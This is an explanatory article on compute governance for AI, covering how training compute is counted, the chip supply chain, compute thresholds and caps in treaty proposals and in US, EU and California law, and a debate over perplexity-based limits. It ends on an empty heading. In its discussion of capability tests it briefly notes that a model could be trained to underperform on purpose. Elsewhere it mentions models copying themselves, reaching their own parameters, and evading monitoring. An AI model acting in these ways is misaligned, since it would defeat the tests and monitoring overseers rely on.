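# Compute governance for AI safety: the case for and against, and why some national frameworks leave it out

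## Compute, training runs and the points where governments can act

In compute governance, a government monitors or limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through AI chips, data centres and the size of training runs. "Compute" means both the computing power used to train or run an AI model and the chips that supply it. Some laws attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Several national frameworks, including India's 2025 guidelines and the United States' voluntary 2026 framework, contain no rules for training runs.

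### How engineers count compute

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets those numbers by computation on data, which for a language model is text split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Most runs have two stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes pre-training, which teaches the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and then post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

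Pre-training has usually taken most of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the compute for fine-tuning Llama 3 on example answers, one part of its post-training, at about 1 per cent of the pre-training figure. The study also cites an estimate that post-training took roughly 20 per cent of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which suggests that post-training's share may be growing.

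Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, performed over a whole training run. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

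### The size of a 10^26 FLOP run

Developers do not need to count operations one by one. For language models they use an approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many operations, adding four. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this reasoning, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses the formula as the standard one.

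Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes about 10^26 FLOP, since six times the product of those two numbers is 1.02 × 10^26. The 10^26 figure recurs in American rules on AI. Many other combinations give the same total, such as a model half the size trained on twice as many tokens.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, which matches the figure Meta reports. The match is limited evidence that the formula is accurate, since Meta may well have used the same one. Erben and colleagues ran a better test by comparing the formula with records of hardware use for 23 estimates. The two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the factor of ten between legal thresholds.

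In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only part of the network works on any one token, so N should include only the active parameters. Trinity Large, one of the models whose compute *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion at a time. With 17 trillion tokens, that comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high and would wrongly put the model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

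Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, also changes how training compute is calculated. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts about ten operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass that generates the answer, two for a forward pass through a reference copy of the model, and the usual six for learning.

### From operations to chips and days

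One can also calculate the same total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice (their utilisation). If each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 20,000 chips deliver 8 × 10^18 per second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days.

This assumes that every chip runs without a break, that the developer uses 16-bit numbers, and that nobody counts failed runs or earlier experiments. NVIDIA, the largest designer of AI chips, lists its H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure applies only "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros in the calculation and that training generally does not use. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in an older datasheet from NVIDIA (2024).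 The realistic peak is therefore about 990 trillion (9.9 × 10^14) FLOP per second, and the example assumes 40 per cent of it.

That is a reasonable share for a large run. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical. Meta got 38 to 43 per cent when training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56 per cent, but for a job of about 15,600 chip-hours, compared with about 70 million in the example.

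Chips of this generation work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in 8-bit roughly halves the time without changing the FLOP count. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark assumed 8-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Under those assumptions, 10^26 FLOP takes 35 million chip-hours and costs about $69 million, which Clark raised to $104 million to allow for bugs and cluster failures. The 16-bit example would cost about $139 million at the same price per chip-hour, before that allowance.

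In practice, a developer would probably use more chips and finish sooner. Erben and colleagues report that leading runs usually last two to four months, and that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

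Legal thresholds on training are set in total operations, but writing on AI policy sometimes describes FLOP as a rate per second. Maginative's *U.S. Commerce Department Proposes New Reporting Rules for Frontier AI Model Providers*, a trade-press article, gave a training threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". No existing machine can run at that rate, which would take about a hundred billion H100s at full speed. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of all kinds by late 2025. Spelling adds to the confusion, because "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second, while "FLOPs" is usually the plural of FLOP.

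Some rules do use a rate, but for clusters of chips and not for training runs. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 covered both training runs of more than 10^26 operations in total and clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Reaching the cluster threshold would take about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. The rule's text in ETO Agora, a collection of AI policy documents, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one could halve the total.

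### Compute after training, and capability with less of it

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to produce answers after training. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N for training. A single answer therefore uses little compute compared with a training run, but a model's total inference compute overtakes its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For the trillion-parameter example, that is about 51 trillion tokens. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that for widely used systems, total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Developers can also use more compute on each answer by letting a model reason at length before it replies.

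Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises with better training methods, model designs and data. The same article cites research on language models which found that improved algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

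Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model acquires some of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute, and applying 6ND to the smaller model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Whether the smaller model's total should include any of the larger model's compute depends on the definition. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the larger model uses to guide the smaller one during training, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself.

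### The supply chain

The chips come from a long production chain, with few firms at most steps. It begins with lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet light, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). ASML sells to foundries, the factories that fabricate chips. One foundry company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is building plants in the United States, Japan and Germany. TSMC also joins each chip to a stack of fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

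The designers develop the chips and order them from manufacturers. NVIDIA accounted for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei for most of the rest. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it has its chips made through a partly separate supply chain, which supplied roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025.

Most finished chips go into data centres that belong to a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* concludes from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

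Developers, who train the models, are at the end of the chain. Many firms train models, but few train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers, of which OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud firms. Some companies carry out several steps in the chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains frontier models, so rules aimed at cloud firms and rules aimed at developers may both apply to it.

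### The instruments

Governments have used or considered six main instruments, each imposing a duty on a different part of this chain or on a different activity.

| Instrument | What it requires | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | A licence to send advanced chips, or the equipment for making them, to certain countries or customers | The exporter, often a chip designer, equipment maker or reseller |
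| Customer checks | Verification of who is renting large amounts of compute | The cloud firm |
| Cluster registration | An entry in a government record of large chip clusters, with their size and owner | The cluster's owner or operator |
| Compute reporting | Notice to a government of large training runs or large clusters | The developer, or the cluster's owner |
| Compute threshold | Further duties, such as safety tests, once training compute passes a set total | The developer |
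| Cap | A limit on compute that no training run may exceed | The developer, and the chip designer if the limit is built into hardware |

Export controls act before a chip reaches its user. The American controls define restricted chips largely by performance, and have applied to advanced AI chips for China since October 2022. A licence for shipping hardware does not cover remote access, where a customer rents chips in a data centre in another country. Customer checks apply to these rentals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares them to banks' identity checks. The cloud firm establishes who the customer is, who ultimately owns the customer's business and what the compute is for. In one proposal that Ansari discusses, the firm would also keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total neared a regulatory threshold, without looking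 at the customer's data or code.

Registration and reporting give a government information but do not by themselves restrict anything. A single rule can combine them, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Its rule would have required quarterly reports from American companies and individuals that had large clusters or carried out large training runs, or that planned to within six months. According to Mayer Brown, the department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed the reporting thresholds.

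Governments can use a compute threshold to trigger obligations for developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it may still train and release a larger model.

A compute cap would forbid training runs above a set limit. Caps have so far only been proposed, and the most ambitious proposals would build the limit into the chip. Ansari describes one such design, in which tamper-proof hardware counts operations and halts the computation at a fixed total.

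## The case for governing compute: thresholds, reporting and limits

Some supporters of compute governance want a compute threshold to identify the few models worth examining closely. Others want a cap on compute for all developers, because they think it unsafe for anyone to train much more capable models yet. Both groups start from the same claims about why compute is a good target for regulation.

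### Why compute, and not data, algorithms or people

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out those claims at length. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. Building a model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people, and a government that wants to influence which models exist has to act on one of these inputs or on the finished model. The paper rates each option on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and the concentration of its supply chain. Compute scores "high" on all four, and no other input scores "high" on any. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, but the paper gives concrete reasons for them.

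Large-scale compute is hard to hide because the data centres that house it can cover several football fields and need permits, cooling and a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it, however, so according to the paper, owners would have to report how customers use their machines.

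Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can refuse or cut off a user. Published data and algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can easily copy them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips also have a finite capacity, so one customer's use of a chip leaves less for others.

Anyone with access to a cluster can count its chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, are a poor guide to who will make the next advance, and proponents add that civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may watch researchers. A few firms also dominate the chip supply chain, and new ones cannot quickly join them. The most advanced lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

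Most product regulation deals with sale and use, so regulating the development of AI needs a separate justification. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to be part of any regime for frontier AI, but give two reasons why such rules would not prevent the worst harms. First, running a single copy of a trained model takes little compute, so a regulator could not find every copy, especially after the model's parameters were stolen or publicly released. Second, some harms do not depend on how widely or in what setting people use a model. One user could obtain the design of a pathogen and pass it on, and a model that only its developer's staff can use might still gain access to private code, including its own parameters.

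### From hardware to a number in a law

The four properties mostly describe hardware. Legal thresholds for models use training compute instead, and that choice needs its own defence. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by four authors including Heim, supplies one. The article, which came out of the Institute for Law & AI, lists six advantages of training compute as a legal trigger:

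- It rises with a model's capabilities, and so with the harm the model could do.
- Developers cannot do without it, and cutting it usually makes the model worse.
- It is an objective quantity that regulators can compare across different hardware.
- Developers can estimate it before training begins.
- Outsiders can check it afterwards.
- It costs a lot, so a high total identifies developers that can afford to comply.

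The items on measurement and checking have the clearest link to the earlier paper. Cloud firms already bill by the chip-hour, so a regulator could work out the size of a training run from their records. Without a check like this, the regulator would have to trust developers to report whether they had crossed a threshold.

The most important safety advantage of using compute as a measure is that it can be known before training starts. A developer chooses the model's size and the amount of data while planning the training run, so it knows how much compute the run will use months before anyone can test the model's capabilities. A government can therefore ask for stronger security during training, when a thief could already steal a partly trained model.

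The first of the six is the weakest. The article calls training compute an imprecise indicator of risk, because small specialised models for biology could be dangerous with little compute, and improvements made after training can help as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. It adds that the industry has no standard way to measure and report total training compute. The article concludes that a threshold should serve as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and should come with a way to update it.

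### A threshold that selects models for testing

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, briefly describes the resulting design. It appeared a few weeks after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that used a compute threshold. Newsom asked whether regulators should look at a system's "actual risks" instead. The article argues that they can do both, in two stages.

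The regulator first sets a threshold just above the compute used to train existing models that have proved safe. At the time, this meant somewhere between the compute used for GPT-4 and that expected for its successor. Developers planning a training run below the threshold have no further duties, but those planning one above it must have the model tested for specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, carrying out serious cyberattacks or copying itself to other machines.

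Compute determines which models must be tested, but the second stage depends only on the test results. If the tests find no dangerous capability, the developer may release the model, however much compute it used, and the regulator can raise the threshold for the next generation. If they find one, restrictions follow.

The design targets what Transformer calls "anticipated" risks, which come from capabilities that no model has yet but that one may soon acquire. Frontier language models had consistently been trained with the most compute, so a new capability would probably appear first in the largest training run. As Transformer acknowledges, this argument does not extend to harms that small models already cause, such as fake sexual images.

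Advocates call this approach light because it reaches few developers. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and a rule that relied on them alone would have to apply them to every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no such risk. Start-ups could not afford this testing, though large companies could. The number of tests a compute threshold requires depends heavily on where it is set. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that by mid-2024 more than 200 models had passed 10^23 FLOP and no known model had passed 10^26. A threshold of 10^23 would have required hundreds of tests, while one of 10^26 would have required none until Grok 3 in early 2025.

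The comparison is fair only if the alternative is to test everything. A regulator could instead choose whom to test using another indicator, such as the developer's spending or number of users. Transformer argues that these indicators track capability less well than compute does, and that many of them become known only after release. This is a good answer for user numbers but a weaker one for spending, which developers also plan in advance and which, according to the article, is closely tied to compute.

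The article concedes that a threshold on training compute could miss some dangerous models, because reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 gain much of their ability after pre-training. It suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or adding a clause to cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. It admits that the clause is "a bit of a fudge", and the clause brings back part of the problem, since somebody has to find out which smaller models perform that well.

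The tests are a more serious difficulty. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives strong reasons against using capability tests as the only trigger. Small changes in a question's wording can change a model's score, and test questions can leak into the training data. Evaluators have no agreed method, outsiders often lack the access to check results, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that the model lacks one. These problems also weaken the second stage of the two-stage design, where test results alone decide what a developer may do. They are a large part of why people who want a cap think testing is not enough.

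### Treaty proposals that set a cap

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four focus on how to verify an agreement and leave the threshold open. The other four, all from 2025, give numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues).

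| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

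The bans set compute limits that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would exceed the two lower limits and need a licence under the two higher ones. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half of what the higher limits allow.

The limits on speed can matter more than the limits on totals. In 16-bit arithmetic, 10^19 FLOP per second is the full speed of about 10,000 H100s, and a machine running at that rate would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under *A Narrow Path*, a developer would therefore reach the speed limit long before the limit on total compute. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about four months. A speed limit also gives other countries time to notice and respond if someone breaks the rules.

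### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues propose the strictest of the four caps. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think learning how could take decades.

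The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Koopmanschap and Barten list a separate ban, at 10^23 FLOP, on further training of an existing model. People could keep using existing models.

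The ban would start below the amount of compute used to train frontier models in 2025, when the proposal appeared. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could train either of them again. The paper gives two reasons for such a low limit. First, nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be fatal, while setting it too low would only mean losing some useful technology. Second, better algorithms and data would make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time the treaty took effect than it was in 2025.

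To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and keep every large cluster under inspection. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, together they would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. The chip limit would therefore not stop someone from secretly crossing the lower threshold, but it would make the banned runs impractically slow.

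That protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, in about four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today, and the 16 unmonitored chips could complete it in less than three weeks. The proposal therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are "not excited" about it, but they think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work.

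They also explain why governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control every place where it could run, which is far more intrusive than controlling a few large training runs. A model that can do AI research might also find better algorithms that make the cap useless.

The paper acknowledges that the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain surveillance powers that they could abuse. It also accepts that no government currently has the will to sign such a treaty. Whether the ban is justified depends on how large one thinks the danger is. These drawbacks may look small to a reader who agrees that there is at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, as the paper says many experts do, but the convenience of counting FLOP would not justify the ban to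 someone who puts the chance far lower.

### Where filters and caps conflict

A filter and a cap can use the same unit, reports and records from cloud firms, and some proposals combine them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes schemes in which duties increase with compute, ending in a prohibition with narrow exceptions at the highest level. Sastry and colleagues include caps built into hardware among the policies they discuss, but note that they disagree among themselves about which policies, if any, are desirable. The disagreement between supporters of filters and caps is over whether a threshold should identify models for closer scrutiny or limit how much compute developers can use.

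One disagreement is over where to set the compute threshold and which way it should move. The two-stage design sets it at or above the frontier and raises it as each generation of models passes its tests. The treaty proposal sets it below the frontier and would have to keep lowering it if research continued. A government could not satisfy both camps by choosing a figure in between.

Filters and caps also differ in how precisely compute must measure danger. If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer pays for a round of tests, but if a cap catches one, nobody gets to use it. A rough correlation between compute and danger may therefore be enough for a filter. Justifying a cap takes either a much closer correlation or a strong belief that allowing even one dangerous model would be an irreversible mistake. Scher and colleagues rely on that belief.

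The camps also differ on how many countries have to take part. One country can learn something useful by applying a filter to its own developers, but the main effect of a cap in only one country is to let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on perplexity rather than compute (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, connects the proposal to a call in September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for AI companies to slow down together. That call left open how to measure the pace.

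The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, in text it had not seen during training. The loss is the average over all T tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, provided the loss uses the natural logarithm, as it usually does. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

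OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of about 2.7) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (about 2.5), according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). At a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. These figures are the evidence for Pachocki's view that modest improvements in prediction bring large changes in what models can do.

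Under the proposal, companies would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard, so companies could lift the cap step by step. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

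One clear advantage of loss over a FLOP count is that loss falls when a developer uses a better algorithm to train a stronger model with the same compute. A limit on loss would therefore cover the improvements in pre-training that led Scher and colleagues to propose a ban on research.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A developer can shift the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous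 path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

His figures for four OpenAI models support the first point. They set each model's loss beside its score on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
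| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of what happened after pre-training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by small errors in it.

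A cap on total training compute would count reinforcement learning, whereas loss leaves out everything after pre-training. But a FLOP count does not capture gains in efficiency, so a small amount of well-designed reinforcement learning could still add a lot of capability.

A regulator can estimate a FLOP total from the number of chips used and how long they ran, without seeing the model. To check a loss figure, it would need access to the model and to the text used for the measurement, which at both companies is private code. oaoage notes that because each company uses its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not the loss figures. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

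Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers the public three kinds of figures, including how the company divides its compute among different uses. This is a form of compute reporting, but it is voluntary and the company chooses what to disclose.

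## Compute thresholds in law: the United States, the European Union and South Korea

For about a year, the US government could compel AI developers to report on their largest models under Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden's successor revoked the order, but its threshold of 10^26 operations now appears in US state laws and in South Korea's rules. The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations.

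### Executive Order 14110

The order told the Commerce Department to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". The department's later proposal in the Federal Register (2024) repeats the definition: general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A definition like that is hard to apply before a model exists. The order therefore supplied figures for the department to use until it wrote technical conditions of its own. The order's text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, lists three:

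- a model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- a computing cluster in a single data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

The count included integer operations, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by training with a different number format. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, so the cluster of 20,000 chips that would need 145 days to perform 10^26 FLOP could perform 10^23 in about three and a half hours.

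Developers above the threshold had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

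The order also required the department to propose rules on remote access. American cloud firms would have had to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks, and foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to check their customers' identities. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, and the department could revise all of these figures without going back to Congress.

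### The proposed reporting rule

In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing such models. Its September 2024 proposal would have replaced that single survey with a permanent reporting requirement. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry to assess whether it can supply the country's defence. The department argued that it needed to know which models military suppliers could rely on, how secure those models were, and what an adversary might do with similar ones. The proposal did not allow the department to delay or stop a training run.

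Each quarter, a company would have emailed the department a short notice. The department would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

The proposal also raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. The order had applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whereas the proposal applied to any "training run" above that figure. The proposal's definition of training included fine-tuning, but it did not specify whether a developer that built a model in several stages had to add up the operations used in each.

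The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that the reporting rule would require 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. That workload is a weak objection to the rule, though companies might still have worried about giving the government such sensitive information.

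Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, before the department had made the rule final. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among dozens of Biden's orders that Trump cancelled, and gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, but it did not affect the Defense Production Act or an older order delegating powers under it, both of which the proposal relied on. A later administration could therefore probably bring back compute reporting without a new law, if Congress keeps the Act in force. Current federal policy on frontier models, under Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary oversight rather than licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

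### California's two bills

California's legislature tried to go much further than the federal order when it passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and added a second condition, that the compute had cost at least $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of such models, above a lower compute threshold and a cost of $10 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the bill with later state laws and with European rules.

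The two conditions set similar thresholds at the time, since Clark's two cost estimates for a run of 10^26 FLOP, with and without an allowance for failures, fall on either side of $100 million. But a cost condition weakens as chips improve, because a run of the same size gets cheaper each year. A developer could eventually have used well over 10^26 FLOP to train a model for less than $100 million and had no obligations under the bill.

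SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and outside auditors. Cluster operators would have had to run customer checks on anyone renting enough compute to train a covered model. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely, including its copies and modified versions. CSIS reports that European legislators had never considered shutdown powers or duties for compute providers, despite the EU's reputation for strict regulation.

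A year later he signed SB 53, a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost condition and the shutdown requirement, and it places duties only on developers, no longer on cluster operators or auditors. In defining a frontier model, the law counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. The federal proposal had left open which stages count.

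The law has two tiers, which Kodama and Chen (2026) describe in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide by the evaluation group METR for laboratory staff. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not punish risk-management staff for warning the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

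A frontier developer counts as "large" if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and works with outside parties. A company that breaks its published commitments can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

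In the passages of the code that Kodama and Chen quote, the duty to report incidents falls on any "frontier developer", and only the heavier duties are limited to a "large" one. This contradicts CSIS, which treats the revenue figure as a condition for the whole law. A new, well-funded laboratory that trains a very large model before it earns much would have to report incidents but would not have to publish a safety framework. However, the penalty clause covers only large developers, so enforcement is weaker for the lower tier.

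SB 53 sets its figures in the statute, so changing them takes another act of the legislature. The Department of Technology can recommend changes each year but cannot make them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset that bill's compute thresholds from 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if less wealthy developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but the final law omits that provision.

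### New York and Illinois

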